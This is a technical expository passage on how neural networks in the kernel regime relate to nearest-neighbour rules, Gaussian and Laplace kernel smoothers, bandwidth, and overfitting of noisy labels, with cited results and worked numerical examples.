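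Eilers and colleagues describe a more extreme case, networks whose units output only +1 or −1. They approximate the jump between these values with increasingly steep smooth functions and find that the NTK's similarity between an input and itself grows without limit. The similarities between different inputs become negligible by comparison, so the outputs shrink toward zero and the NTK is useless for regression. The signs of the outputs remain informative, though, and Eilers and colleagues show that the NTK still defines a classifier.

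### Votes that fit every training label

Kernel regression returns the training labels exactly, but the Gaussian smoother does not. At the training point 3, it gives class B only 0.87. This difference does not separate kernel machines from votes in general, even if we set aside the one-neighbour rule, a vote that also returns the labels exactly.

Belkin and colleagues construct votes that fit every training label by letting an example's weight grow without limit as x approaches it. They average the labels of the k nearest examples with weights such as (r/R)^−δ, where r is the distance to the example, R is the distance to the (k+1)th neighbour and δ is a positive constant. At a training input, the example there has infinite weight, so the output equals its label. A short distance away, the other neighbours' labels also contribute, which averages out the noise. Belkin and colleagues prove that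 if the inputs are uniformly distributed, the true class probability is smooth and δ is less than half the dimension, then a suitable k makes the squared error fall at the fastest rate that any method can guarantee.

Simplicial interpolation divides the space between training points into simplices (triangles in two dimensions) and interpolates linearly between the corners of each one. The weights are non-negative and add up to 1, so the prediction is a vote among the d + 1 training examples at the corners, where d is the number of dimensions. If the true class is the same throughout a simplex but one corner has the wrong label, the one-nearest-neighbour rule misclassifies about 1/d of the simplex, while linear interpolation misclassifies about 1/2^d. In 20 dimensions, these fractions are about 5% and one in a million.

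A Gaussian kernel machine can do much worse with noisy labels. *Beyond Benign Overfitting in Nadaraya-Watson Interpolators* (2025) cites a 2024 result that if the noise is large enough, fitting every label with a Gaussian kernel is at least as bad as predicting a constant away from the training data, whatever the bandwidth. Rules that fit every label differ only in what they predict between the training inputs. *Interpolation in Statistical Learning* shows that at the training inputs, their expected squared error on a fresh label is twice that of the best possible rule, whose error equals the noise variance.

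Belkin and colleagues call neighbour rules and kernel smoothers "direct" methods, because they need no fitting, and call kernel machines and neural networks "inverse" methods. They remark that direct methods often perform adequately but are rarely the most accurate in practice. This gives some reason to doubt that a highly accurate network is only a smoother, at least one with an off-the-shelf kernel.

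### Infinitely deep networks

Depth can also make the Gram matrix diagonal. In *Wide and Deep Neural Networks Achieve Optimality for Classification*, Radhakrishnan, Belkin and Uhler (2022) study kernel regression with the NTK of an infinitely wide network as the number of layers also grows to infinity. They label the two classes +1 and −1 and predict the class from the sign of the output. Each unit in the network applies a nonlinear activation function σ. The limit depends on σ through its mean output A = E[σ(z)] and its mean slope A′ = E[σ′(z)], where z is a standard Gaussian random variable.

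| Mean output A | Mean slope A′ | Classifier at infinite depth | Example of σ(x) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | One-neighbour rule | (x² − 1)/√2 |
| 0 | not 0 | Smoother with a singular kernel | (x³ + (√6 − 3)x)/√12 |
| not 0 | any | Majority vote of the whole training set | ReLU |

A singular kernel goes to infinity as the distance between two inputs goes to zero, like the weights of Belkin and colleagues. Majority vote means every input gets the label of the larger class. The proof for this last row is not quite complete, as explained below.

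The proof tracks how the similarity of two inputs changes from layer to layer. All inputs have length 1 and no negative coordinates, so the inner product c of two inputs lies between 0 and 1. Radhakrishnan and colleagues scale the activation so that E[σ(z)²] = 1. Each layer then replaces c with g(c), the average of σ(u)σ(v) over Gaussian numbers u and v with correlation c. The NTK at any depth can be computed from g and its slope, so taking the depth to infinity means applying g repeatedly on the interval from 0 to 1.

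For σ(x) = (x² − 1)/√2, the function is g(c) = c². Suppose a new input has inner products of 0.9 and 0.8 with its two nearest training examples. After five layers these become 0.034 and 0.0008, and their ratio grows from 1.1 to 43. The ratio keeps growing with depth, so eventually the nearest example outweighs all the others combined. By the theorem, the limit is exactly the one-neighbour rule whenever A and A′ are both zero.

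If A is zero but A′ isn't, small similarities shrink by a factor of A′² per layer, and their ratios level off. The cubic activation in the table has g(c) = (c³ + c)/2. After five layers, it reduces similarities of 0.9 and 0.8 to 0.17 and 0.08, and their ratio levels off at about 2.2 with more layers. Several neighbours therefore still influence the prediction. The similarity between different training examples shrinks to zero, but each example's similarity to itself does not, so the Gram matrix approaches a multiple of the identity. K⁻¹ then only rescales the prediction, and kernel regression becomes a kernel smoother.

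After rescaling, the kernel of this smoother is

K(x, x′) = R / ‖x − x′‖^α, with α = −2 log(A′²) / log(B′)

Here B′ = E[σ′(z)²], and R depends on the distance but stays bounded and doesn't vanish as the distance goes to zero. The power law arises because two very close inputs take many layers to drift apart. Each layer multiplies the small gap 1 − c by about B′, so halving the gap adds a fixed number of layers before the similarity starts to shrink steadily. With each added layer, the similarity is multiplied by A′² one fewer time, so it rises by a fixed factor each time the gap halves.

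The exponent α determines which examples dominate the vote. In d dimensions, the number of training examples between distance r and 2r from the input x grows as r^d, and each has a weight of about r^−α. If α is greater than d, the closest example tends to dominate. If α is less than d, the many distant examples do, and the result resembles a majority vote. At α = d, every doubling of the distance contributes about the same total weight. As the data set grows, more of the doublings close to x contain examples, so nearby examples together come to dominate, though no single one decides the result.

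Radhakrishnan and colleagues prove that if A = 0, A′ ≠ 0 and −log(A′²)/log(B′) = d/2, the classifier is optimal, meaning that its error rate approaches the lowest possible rate as the number of training examples grows. They first show that the network becomes a singular-kernel smoother, then extend a 1998 theorem by Devroye, Györfi and Krzyżak that such smoothers are optimal when α = d. The convergence is slow. Radhakrishnan and colleagues cite a logarithmic rate, which fits the argument above because the number of doublings grows only with the logarithm of the number of examples.

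The paper also gives an explicit activation for every dimension. For d of 2 or more, it is a cubic polynomial that combines (x² − 1)/√2 with a cubic term and a linear term. The coefficients of the cubic and linear terms are proportional to 2^(−d/4). For d = 784, the number of pixels in a small digit image, that factor is about 10⁻⁵⁹. Rounding in ordinary computer arithmetic would erase both terms and leave the activation of the one-neighbour rule. At that dimension, the theorem separates two classifiers that no one could tell apart in practice.

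The result also assumes that the networks are fully connected and have no bias terms, and that the data have a density on the part of the unit sphere where all coordinates are non-negative. Depth goes to infinity first, with the training set fixed, and then the training set grows. Radhakrishnan and colleagues leave open whether finite networks that fit their training data can be optimal too.

The theorems also leave out the random initial function f₀, so they describe the average of infinitely many networks. This omission is serious for the first two rows of the table, because the outputs shrink toward zero with depth and only their signs carry information. In a single network the contribution of f₀ does not shrink, so it would overwhelm the vote, and a very deep network of this kind would classify new inputs almost at random.

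### ReLU and balanced classes

ReLU is never negative, so its mean output is above zero. As the layers accumulate, inner products drift toward 1 instead of 0. Divided by the number of layers, the NTK approaches ¼ for any two different inputs and 1 for an input with itself. Every training example ends up equally similar to x and to every other example. The Gram matrix is not diagonal, but it is simple enough to invert by hand, and for n training examples the output is

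f(x) = (sum of all the labels) / (n + 3)

With 60 training examples labelled +1 and 40 labelled −1, the network fits every training label but outputs 20/103, or about 0.19, for every new input.

For other activations with a non-zero mean output, the result depends on B′. If B′ is greater than 1, self-similarity grows without limit while the other similarities converge to a common value, which gives majority vote. If B′ is less than 1, all similarities, including self-similarity, converge to the same value. The Gram matrix then has no inverse in the limit, so the proof adds a ridge term and lets it shrink to zero. ReLU, suitably scaled, has B′ = 1. Every activation with B′ = 1 that researchers have analysed gives majority vote, but Radhakrishnan and colleagues have no general proof.

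If the two classes have the same number of examples, the labels add up to zero and there is no majority. The proof assumes a nonzero sum, so the theorem does not apply to balanced data, which many benchmarks use.

A very deep but finite network still has an output in this case. Its similarities differ slightly from ¼, and these small differences decide the class. To first order, the formula for balanced classes gives

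f(x) ≈ (4/3) × (excess similarity to the +1 examples − excess similarity to the −1 examples) + constant

where excess similarity is the total deviation from ¼ and the constant doesn't depend on x. This is a comparison of similarities with a threshold, much like the rule that compares average similarities to two classes. The majority-vote theorem therefore describes only the largest part of the output, which happens to contain no information about x. Even a slight imbalance changes little at moderate depth. With 51 examples against 49, the majority contributes only 2/103, which the excess similarities can outweigh until the network is very deep. The theorem is thus poor evidence that deep ReLU networks of realistic depth ignore their inputs.

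### Training on heavily corrupted images

Noise can make training examples equally similar even when the network is not very deep. In *Neural networks become centroid classifiers when trained on heavily corrupted inputs*, Tahmassebpur, Bhuiyan and colleagues (2026) gave each pixel in the training images a probability p of being replaced by a random value. They kept the labels correct and tested on clean images. The networks had three hidden layers of 128 ReLU units and were trained on about 54,000 images with the usual classification loss.

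At p = 0.75, people can hardly recognise the images, but the networks still classified around 80% to 90% of clean test images correctly on MNIST (handwritten digits), and 70% to 80% on Fashion-MNIST (clothing) and KMNIST (Japanese characters). At p = 0.8, accuracy was still about 70% or higher on all three datasets, compared with 10% for guessing.

To explain this, Tahmassebpur and colleagues analyse kernel regression with the NTK when p is close to 1. They normalise every clean image to have mean 0 and variance 1 across its pixels. At p = 1 the training images are pure noise. Apart from random fluctuations, all training images then have the same similarity to themselves, all pairs of different training images are equally similar, and all training images are equally similar to the test image. The Gram matrix therefore has one value on the diagonal and another everywhere else, as it does for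 a very deep ReLU network. Multiplying the labels by its inverse subtracts the average label from each one and rescales the result. Since the test image is equally similar to every training image, every class gets the same output.

If a small fraction 1 − p of the pixels survives, the similarity between a test image x and a noisy training image rises by an amount proportional to (1 − p) x · xᵢ, where xᵢ is the clean training image. Similarities between different training images change much less, because both images are noisy and a signal pixel has to survive in each. Further layers multiply the increase by a constant that is the same for all training images. Adding up the images of each class gives, for class j,

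f_j(x) ≈ a + b(1 − p)(n/C) × x · (m_j − m)/d + noise

Here n is the number of training images, C is the number of classes and d is the number of pixels. The centroid m_j is the average of the clean images in class j, and m is the average of all the clean images. The constants a and b depend on the activation, the depth and the noise distribution, but not on the class. With the normalisation above and noise of variance 1, b can't be negative. With other noise it can be, and when b is negative, the rule picks the least similar class.

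Each training image thus contributes a vote for its own class, weighted by its inner product with x, and the rule picks the class with the highest average. Distant images count as well as near ones, and an image dissimilar enough to x can have a negative weight. Tahmassebpur and colleagues call the rule nearest-class-mean. Strictly, it picks the class mean with the largest inner product with x, which is guaranteed to be the nearest only if all the class means have the same length.

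The noise term has a typical size of √(n/(Cd)), so the squared ratio of signal to noise grows as (1 − p)² × d × n/C. Many images that are each nearly worthless can together produce a good classifier, because averaging reduces the noise but not the class mean. Tahmassebpur and colleagues tested this at p = 0.97 by varying the number of images from 1,000 to 4,000 and enlarging them from 784 to 4,096 pixels. On logarithmic axes, the measured squared ratio rose with nd at a slope of 1.03, against a predicted slope of 1.

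In the experiments with 128 units per layer, the accuracy matched that of the clean centroid rule near p = 0.9. This is weak evidence, because the centroid rule's accuracy doesn't depend on p, and a falling accuracy curve that starts above it must cross it somewhere. In a separate, more convincing experiment, Tahmassebpur and colleagues trained networks with 2,048 units per layer on 4,000 images with the squared loss, and averaged the outputs over 100 noisy training sets with 50 networks each. At p = 0.97, the formula reproduced the average outputs for all test images and classes almost exactly, with only two constants fitted per data set. Networks with more layers and ReLU units also followed it. Below about p = 0.9, the networks begin to depart from the formula, and their accuracy advantage over it grows as the images get cleaner. The high accuracies at p = 0.75 therefore depend partly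 on structure in the images that the class averages leave out.

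## Gaussian similarity, bandwidth and the kernels that networks have

The bandwidth of a Gaussian smoother controls how many training examples influence its vote. A small bandwidth gives the nearest-neighbour rule, and a large one gives a majority vote of the whole training set. Networks in the kernel regime have no single bandwidth setting. If they use ReLU units, their kernel has a sharp peak at zero distance, like the Laplace kernel exp(−r/ℓ), where r is the distance between two inputs and ℓ is the bandwidth. The Gaussian's peak is rounded. The two shapes perform about equally well on standard benchmarks, but when a kernel machine fits noisy labels exactly, the rounded peak can cause far larger errors.

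### From nearest neighbour to majority vote

In the three-point example, with class A at 0 and 1 and class B at 3, the bandwidth alone decides which class wins at the new input 2.2:

| Bandwidth s | Share of class B | Effective number of neighbours |
|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 0.99 | 1.0 |
| 0.5 | 0.83 | 1.4 |
| 1 | 0.56 | 2.2 |
| 2 | 0.40 | 2.9 |
| 10 | 0.34 | 3.0 |

The effective number of neighbours is 1 divided by the sum of the squared shares. A plain average over that many examples would be as noisy as the weighted vote.

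With bandwidth s, an example at distance r₁ weighs exp((r₂² − r₁²)/(2s²)) times as much as one at distance r₂. The closer example's share of the vote approaches 100% as s shrinks towards zero, while a large s makes all examples count nearly equally. The winner changes at a bandwidth of about 1.21.

### Why the bandwidth can't shrink quickly in high dimension

A smoother is consistent if its estimate approaches the true class probability as the training set grows. Classically, this requires the bandwidth s to shrink to zero and the effective number of neighbours to grow without limit. In d dimensions, the number of the n training examples within one bandwidth of x is roughly proportional to n × s^d, so the second condition is that n × s^d goes to infinity.

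The two conditions conflict, as they do for the nearest-neighbour rule. If the class probability has a bounded slope, averaging over a region of size s causes an error proportional to s, and label noise adds an error of about 1/√(n s^d). Halving both errors requires halving s and quadrupling n s^d, which takes 2^(d+2) times as many examples. That is 8 times as many in one dimension, 4,096 times in ten dimensions, and more than 10²³⁶ times in the 784 dimensions of a small digit image. For smoother probabilities, where the first error is proportional to s², the factor is 2^(d/2+2), or 128 in ten dimensions. Real images vary in far fewer directions than they have pixels, so the figure for 784 dimensions overstates how many examples are needed.

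Conn and Li (2017), in *An Oracle Property of The Nadaraya-Watson Kernel Estimator*, showed that the smoother can lose less accuracy in high dimensions if the true function depends on only one or a few weighted sums of the input's coordinates. Measuring distance only along the directions those sums define makes the problem much lower-dimensional. A network could gain in the same way by learning which directions matter, but its kernel would have to change during training, and in the kernel regime it stays fixed.

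### When a few examples dominate

Zavatone-Veth and Pehlevan (2024), in *Nadaraya-Watson kernel smoothing as a random energy model*, worked out what the smoother predicts when the training set grows exponentially with the dimension. The random energy model is a physics model of a system with a very large number of states, each with a random energy. At high temperature the system spreads over exponentially many states, and below a critical temperature it concentrates in a few. In the smoother, training examples correspond to states, and a narrower bandwidth corresponds to a lower temperature.

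The inputs are spread uniformly over a sphere of radius √d, and there are n = exp(αd) training examples, with α fixed. The kernel is exp(β x · x′). On this sphere it is equivalent to a Gaussian kernel of bandwidth s, with β = 1/s², because the squared distance is 2d − 2x · x′ and the factor from the constant 2d cancels when the smoother divides by the total similarity. The labels follow a function g(ρ), where ρ = w · x/d is the overlap between the input x and a hidden direction w, which has the same length as the inputs.

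Let t = x · xᵢ/d be the overlap between the new input and a training example. High overlaps are rare but carry large weights:

- The number of examples with overlap near t is about exp(d(α + ½ log(1 − t²))).
- Each of them has weight exp(dβt).

Their total weight is the product, exp(dφ(t)), with φ(t) = α + βt + ½ log(1 − t²). When d is large, the overlap that maximises φ accounts for nearly all of the vote. But the expected number of examples falls below one at t = √(1 − exp(−2α)), so no higher overlap is available. The maximum of φ reaches this limit at the condensation threshold

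β_c = exp(2α) √(1 − exp(−2α))

Below β_c, exponentially many examples share the vote, and their overlap with x is t* = (√(1 + 4β²) − 1)/(2β). Above β_c, the few nearest examples dominate, and t* stays at √(1 − exp(−2α)) however narrow the bandwidth becomes.

In both phases the smoother predicts g(t*ρ) instead of g(ρ). The dominant examples point partly in the direction of x and otherwise in random directions, so their average overlap with w is t* times x's overlap with w. The prediction is right only if t* is close to 1.

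Zavatone-Veth and Pehlevan simulated α = 0.1 in up to 200 dimensions. At 200 dimensions, n is about 485 million and the threshold is β_c = 0.52, or s = 1.39. With β = 0.1, the effective number of neighbours is about 70 million and t* is 0.10. With β = 1, a few examples dominate and t* is 0.43. Two random inputs are typically 20 apart, and the nearest of the 485 million examples is about 15 away. Raising t* to 0.9 would take about 10⁷² examples.

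The shrinkage matters less for a classifier because it can leave the predicted class unchanged. If g(ρ) is positive for one class and negative for the other, and changes sign at zero, then g(t*ρ) has the same sign as g(ρ), and only the predicted probability moves toward one half. Random fluctuations from a finite training set can still change the class, because ρ is only about 1/√d for a typical input.

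At a training input, the example's own weight is exp(βd). For α = 0.1, this exceeds the total weight of all the other examples once β is above about 0.106. For β between 0.106 and 0.52, the smoother reproduces its training labels almost exactly, but still averages over a very large number of examples when it predicts labels for new inputs. A classifier can therefore memorise its training labels without relying on only a few neighbours at new inputs.

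The derivation isn't rigorous, and Zavatone-Veth and Pehlevan call their investigation very preliminary. In their simulations, the average gap between the smoother and the formula shrank roughly as 1/√d, but the simulations tested predictions at fixed inputs, not the error averaged over inputs. Zavatone-Veth and Pehlevan also contrast the smoother with kernel regression, which for some target functions needs a number of examples that grows only polynomially with d. Both methods predict with a weighted sum of the training labels, so the difference comes from the K⁻¹ in kernel regression. A network that learns such functions from realistic amounts of high-dimensional data can't be a smoother with a fixed Gaussian kernel.

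### ReLU networks have a sharply peaked kernel

The kernel of the two-layer ReLU network from the earlier example differs from a Gaussian in how it falls near its maximum. For inputs of length 1 at an angle θ, the network's infinite-width NTK is cos θ × (180° − θ)/360°. Relative to its maximum, it falls by about θ/180° at small angles, which is 1.1% at 2° and 0.6% at 1°, so halving the angle roughly halves the drop. With a Gaussian kernel, halving the distance would roughly quarter the drop, because exp(−r²/2s²) is close to 1 − r²/2s² when r is near zero.

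The sharp peak comes from the kink in the ReLU. Of the units that are on for one input, a fraction θ/180° are off for the other, where θ is the angle between the inputs. These units add nothing to the kernel, however small θ is, so they lower it by an amount proportional to θ. The Laplace kernel also drops linearly near its peak, since exp(−r/ℓ) is close to 1 − r/ℓ when r is small.

On a sphere, the Gaussian, Laplace and neural tangent kernels all break functions down into the same wave-like patterns, and an eigenvalue gives a kernel's strength for patterns of a given frequency k. In *On the Similarity between the Laplace and Neural Tangent Kernels*, Geifman, Yadav and colleagues (2020) proved that the eigenvalues of the neural tangent kernel for a two-layer ReLU network with biases fall as k^(−d), as they do for the Laplace kernel. For the Gaussian kernel they fall exponentially.

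The number of gradient descent steps needed to learn a pattern is inversely proportional to the pattern's eigenvalue. A ReLU network in the kernel regime therefore needs about k^d steps for a pattern of frequency k, while a Gaussian kernel needs exponentially many. Geifman and colleagues use this to explain an experiment by Belkin, Ma and Mandal in which networks and Laplace kernels took similar numbers of steps to fit noisy labels. Noisy labels change abruptly between neighbouring inputs, so fitting them requires high frequencies.

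*Deep Neural Tangent Kernel and Laplace Kernel Have the Same RKHS* (Chen and Xu, 2020) extended the comparison to ReLU networks of every depth. A kernel's RKHS, or reproducing kernel Hilbert space, is the set of functions that have finite norm under that kernel. On the unit sphere, each kernel is a power series in the inner product u = x · x′, and a sharp peak at u = 1 makes the coefficients of high powers fall slowly. For both the ReLU NTK and the Laplace kernel, the coefficient of uⁿ falls roughly as n^(−3/2). A large enough multiple of either kernel therefore has larger coefficients than the other at every power, so the two kernels have the same RKHS. The Gaussian kernel with bandwidth 1 has coefficients proportional to 1/n!, which falls much faster. At n = 20, 1/n! is about 4 × 10⁻¹⁹, while n^(−3/2) is about 0.01.

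Two kernels can share a function space and still give different predictions. Laplace kernels of every bandwidth share this space, so the theorem can't determine which of them a network resembles. Geifman and colleagues also note that the eigenvalues of the two kernels differ even after shifting and rescaling.

Without biases, a two-layer ReLU network can't represent odd frequencies of 3 or higher, because the ReLU is the sum of x/2, which is linear, and |x|/2, which is even. *An Empirical Analysis of the Laplace and Neural Tangent Kernels* (2022) found experimentally that the bias setting is important for matching the two kernels.

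The Laplace kernel and the NTK differ more when the inputs are not on the sphere. The Laplace kernel depends on the difference between two inputs, whereas the NTK of a ReLU network without biases doubles when the length of one input doubles. Geifman and colleagues therefore also tested homogeneous versions of the standard kernels, which multiply a function of the angle between the inputs by both of their lengths.

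| Test | NTK | Homogeneous Laplace | Homogeneous Gaussian |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90 small data sets, average accuracy | 81.95% | 81.74% | 81.46% |
| SUSY, 5 million examples, AUC | 87.67 | 87.67 | 87.69 |
| HIGGS, 11 million examples, AUC | 82.09 | 82.00 | 81.97 |
| CIFAR-10 images, accuracy | 66.4% | 65.2% | 66.8% |

AUC measures how well a classifier ranks examples of one class above those of the other, and a perfect score is 100. For CIFAR-10, Geifman and colleagues used convolutional versions of the kernels, which apply each kernel to small image patches and then to patches of the resulting values.

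The NTK, Laplace and Gaussian kernels perform almost identically, and the Gaussian beats the Laplace kernel on CIFAR-10, so these benchmarks are weak evidence that networks resemble one kernel in particular. The shapes of the kernels are better evidence. Geifman and colleagues fitted the Laplace and Gaussian kernels to the NTK of a six-layer network, and the Laplace kernel followed it closely at all angles. On HIGGS, a trained deep network reached 88.5, well above every kernel in the table, and the choice among these kernel shapes does not explain that gap.

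### Which activations give Gaussian-like kernels

The activation function determines the shape of the kernel. Simon, Anand and DeWeese (2021), in *Reverse Engineering the Neural Tangent Kernel*, proved that a network with one hidden layer can have almost any rotation-invariant kernel on the sphere as its NTK. The kernel must be a power series in the cosine of the angle between two inputs, with non-negative coefficients that have a finite sum. The Gaussian kernel satisfies this condition, so some activation function produces it exactly.

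A shifted sine comes close. Combining Simon and colleagues' formulas for sine and cosine activations gives, for σ(z) = sin(az + 45°) and inputs of length 1,

K(x, x′) = ½ (1 + a²c) exp(−a²r²/2)

The exponential is a Gaussian kernel with bandwidth 1/a. The factor in front comes from training the hidden weights. If training changes only the output weights, that factor disappears and the kernel is Gaussian up to a constant.

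Common activations are harder to handle because their kernels seldom have simple formulas. Holzmüller and Schölpple (2025), in *Beyond ReLU*, classified them by the first derivative that jumps at zero. Their reference point is the Matérn family, a series of kernels with increasingly rounded peaks that starts at the Laplace kernel and approaches the Gaussian. The results hold for networks with biases and, apart from tanh, also for networks without biases that have at least three layers:

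| Activation | Behaviour at zero | Function space of the NTK |
|---|---|---|
| ReLU, LeakyReLU, SELU | Slope jumps | Same as the Laplace kernel |
| CELU | Slope is continuous, curvature jumps | Same as a Matérn kernel one degree smoother |
| GELU, SiLU, softplus, sigmoid, tanh | Infinitely smooth | Very smooth functions, as for the Gaussian kernel |
| Polynomials | Infinitely smooth | Polynomials up to a fixed degree |

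Holzmüller and Schölpple found that depth doesn't change the function space for activations with a jump. Depth does change it for polynomial activations; for example, each added layer with a cubic activation triples the highest degree.

The smooth activations in the third row have NTKs with a rounded peak, but these may not look Gaussian at the distances between examples in a data set. GELU, for instance, is a smoothed version of the ReLU, and with large enough weights the smoothed region becomes negligible, so the kernel looks sharply peaked except at tiny distances. "Gaussian-like" therefore describes the kernel only in the limit as the distance goes to zero, and this limit may not be relevant to a data set with few close pairs.

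### What sets a network's bandwidth

In a ReLU network, depth narrows the peak. Chen and Xu's expansion shows that if the biases start at zero, the NTK with k hidden layers falls from its maximum by a fraction of about kθ/2π for small angles θ in radians. This initial drop matches that of a Laplace kernel with bandwidth ℓ = 2π/k. The bandwidth is 6.3 with one hidden layer, about three times the diameter of the sphere, and 0.63 with ten. The relative slope with one hidden layer is half the one found above because this network also trains its output weights, which adds a term without a sharp peak.

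Geifman and colleagues fitted Laplace kernels to the NTKs of networks with up to 100 layers and also found narrower kernels at greater depth. But a very deep ReLU kernel levels off at a quarter of its maximum, so it produces a majority vote rather than the one-neighbour rule.

Random initial biases widen the kernel. According to Simon and colleagues, these biases change the correlation between a unit's inputs from c to (σ_w²c + σ_b²)/(σ_w² + σ_b²), where σ_w² and σ_b² are the variances of the weights and biases. If the two variances are equal, inputs at 90° have the correlation that inputs at 60° would have without biases. For a ReLU network with one hidden layer, the kernel's relative slope at its peak is then about half as steep as without biases, by their formula. Biases that start at zero leave this relative slope unchanged.

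The scale of the weights and inputs matters for some activations but not for others. In a ReLU network without biases, multiplying all the weights or inputs by a constant only multiplies the kernel by a constant factor. K⁻¹ cancels this factor at the end of training, so the average prediction doesn't change. With the shifted sine, doubling the first layer's weights or the inputs has the same effect as doubling a. It halves the bandwidth, which makes the kernel more local.

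### Fitting noisy labels exactly

The shape of the peak matters most when two similar training examples have different labels. Suppose a kernel machine with a bandwidth of 1 fits two points on a line, one at 0 with label +1 and one at 0.1 with label −1. The two coefficients are equal and opposite, with size 1/(1 − K), where K is the similarity between the points. The size is 10.5 for the Laplace kernel and 200 for the Gaussian, because the Gaussian's K is much closer to 1.

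These coefficients also affect the outputs for other inputs. At −1, the Laplace machine outputs 0.37 and the Gaussian machine outputs 12. If the second point moves to 0.01, the Laplace output stays at 0.37 but the Gaussian output rises to 121. The Laplace kernel can fit the disagreement with a local kink, whereas the Gaussian kernel produces only very smooth functions, so a steep drop between the two points forces large values elsewhere. In a larger data set, other labels would constrain the function at their own positions, but it could still vary widely between them.

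*Benign, Tempered, or Catastrophic* (Mallinar, Simon and colleagues, 2022) classifies methods by how their error behaves as the training set grows. In benign overfitting, the error approaches the lowest possible value despite the noise. In tempered overfitting, it settles at a higher value. In catastrophic overfitting, the squared error grows without limit, or a classifier ends up no better than guessing.

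Mallinar and colleagues derive the type of overfitting in kernel regression without a ridge penalty from the kernel's eigenvalues, ordered from largest to smallest. If the i-th eigenvalue falls as i^(−a) with a greater than 1, the squared error on noisy test labels approaches a times the noise variance. In d dimensions, the Laplace kernel and the ReLU NTK have a = (d + 1)/d, so fitting the noise adds 1/d of the noise variance to the error. In ten dimensions that is 10%, compared with 100% for the one-neighbour rule. The Gaussian kernel's eigenvalues fall faster than any power of i, and its error diverges.

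The derivation treats the kernel's features as independent Gaussian random numbers, which they are not. As a result, in one dimension the formula predicts the correct type of overfitting but overestimates the amount. It predicts an added error equal to the noise variance. With many examples, however, the Laplace kernel approaches straight-line interpolation, which adds only two thirds of the noise variance because averaging two noisy neighbours cancels some of the noise.

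Cheng, Lucchi and colleagues (2024), in *Characterizing Overfitting in Kernel Ridgeless Regression Through the Eigenspectrum*, replaced the Gaussian assumption with a weaker one. They proved that the error stays between two positive constants (tempered overfitting) when the eigenvalues follow a power law, and grows at least in proportion to the number of examples when they fall exponentially. Their proof still assumes independent features, and they found that tempered overfitting can depend on this independence.

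Mallinar and colleagues ran experiments with inputs on a sphere and pure noise as labels. As predicted, the Laplace kernel's error levelled off as the sample size increased, while the Gaussian's grew. In higher dimensions, the Gaussian's error began to grow only at larger sample sizes. This may be why the Gaussian kernel did so well on CIFAR-10, where the inputs have thousands of dimensions and the labels are fairly clean.

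In an experiment in *A Comprehensive Analysis on the Learning Curve in Kernel Ridge Regression* (2024), with inputs spread over a disk, the Laplace kernel overfitted in a tempered way, while a ReLU NTK without biases overfitted catastrophically. A missing peak in the kernel probably has more to do with this apparent contradiction of the similarity between the NTK and the Laplace kernel than ReLU networks do. The experiment used the NTK formula for inputs of length 1 throughout the disk. For shorter inputs, x · x is below 1, and this formula has no sharp peak at zero distance. A correctly scaled ReLU NTK would keep a sharp peak where the angle between inputs is zero.

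### No bandwidth makes exact fitting harmless

Beaglehole, Belkin and Pandit (2022), in *On the Inconsistency of Kernel Ridgeless Regression in Fixed Dimensions*, proved that choosing a better bandwidth as the data set grows does not avoid the problem for a broad class of kernels, including the Gaussian and the Laplace. They placed training inputs on an evenly spaced grid on a circle, or on its higher-dimensional equivalent, and added noise to the labels. In this setting, kernel regression that fits every label does not converge to the true function, no matter how the bandwidth depends on the data.

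With a narrow bandwidth, each noisy label affects only a small region, but the output falls toward zero between the training points because kernel regression doesn't divide by the total similarity. A wide bandwidth lets the output follow the true function between the points, but it also spreads the noise.

In *Mind the spikes*, Haas, Holzmüller and colleagues (2023) proved a similar result for ReLU NTKs of any fixed depth, with randomly placed inputs on part of a sphere. The failure occurs whenever the training error stays below the noise variance by a fixed fraction, even if the fit isn't exact, so stopping late or adding a tiny ridge penalty doesn't prevent it. Each of the n training points has a surrounding region with volume of about 1/n, and a function without steep spikes stays wrong over a constant fraction of that region, so the total error over all n points doesn't shrink as n grows.

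Their remedy is to add a small, extremely narrow kernel to a smooth one. The narrow kernel gives each example extra similarity to itself and almost none to the others, so the Gram matrix changes from K to roughly K + λI. Away from the training points, the prediction matches ridge regression with the smooth kernel, while thin spikes at those points fit the remaining noise. Haas and colleagues produce such a kernel in a network by adding a tiny high-frequency sine to the ReLU. The trained networks fitted their noisy labels and still predicted well on small, low-dimensional data sets.

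Singular kernels spike at zero distance. Smoothers with weights of 1/r^α are consistent at α = d, as described earlier. Barzilai, Kornowski and Shamir (2025), in *Overfitting Regimes of Nadaraya-Watson Interpolators*, analyzed other exponents when a fraction of the training labels is flipped. If α is greater than d, which makes the vote more local, the error is at most proportional to the fraction flipped, up to a logarithmic factor. If α is less than d, the error for some target functions stays above a positive constant even when almost no labels are flipped. It is therefore safer to set α too high than too low.

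A fixed ridge penalty makes both Gaussian and Laplace kernel regression consistent for functions in their function spaces, and stopping training early has a similar effect. Mallinar and colleagues found the same pattern in deep networks outside the kernel regime. They trained image classifiers after flipping some of the labels at random. Networks trained until they fit every label kept a higher test error even as the data set grew, and the error rose with the share of flipped labels. With early stopping, the test error approached zero, even when a substantial share of the labels were flipped.

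## From kernel sums to class probabilities

A kernel sum can estimate a class probability because least-squares fitting to labels of 0 and 1 estimates that probability, and because the kernel smoother applies Bayes' rule exactly. Most neural classifiers, however, end in a softmax, so the kernel sum produces logits, and training examples multiply the odds of a class instead of adding to its probability. Many different kernel sums also give the same output, so explaining a prediction with one of them requires further evidence.

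### Least squares and Bayes' rule

Suppose an input x belongs to a class with probability p, so that its label is 1 with probability p and 0 otherwise. A predictor that outputs f then has an expected squared error of

p(1 − f)² + (1 − p)f² = (f − p)² + p(1 − p)

The term p(1 − p) comes from the randomness of the label, and no predictor can reduce it. The other term, (f − p)², is smallest at f = p. If p is 0.7, an output of 0.7 has an expected squared error of 0.21, and an output of 1 has 0.30. The class probabilities therefore minimize the expected squared error on one-hot labels, although every label is 0 or 1. They also minimize the expected cross-entropy, the usual classification loss, since −p log q − (1 − p) log(1 − q) is smallest when the output q equals p.

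This argument concerns an average over many labels for the same input. A training set usually has only one label per input, so a kernel machine that fits every label outputs 0 or 1 at the training inputs, whatever the true probabilities are. It has to average over the labels of nearby inputs to get close to p, and a ridge penalty or early stopping encourages this.

Bayes' rule gives the other derivation. Start by estimating how densely each class fills the space around x. A kernel density estimate places a bump around every training example and averages the bumps. For a class c with n_c examples, it is

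density of c at x = (1/n_c) × (sum of K(x, xᵢ)/Z over the examples of c)

where Z is the total volume under one bump. Bayes' rule multiplies each density by the frequency of its class, n_c/n, and divides by the sum over all classes. The factors n_c, n and Z all cancel, leaving

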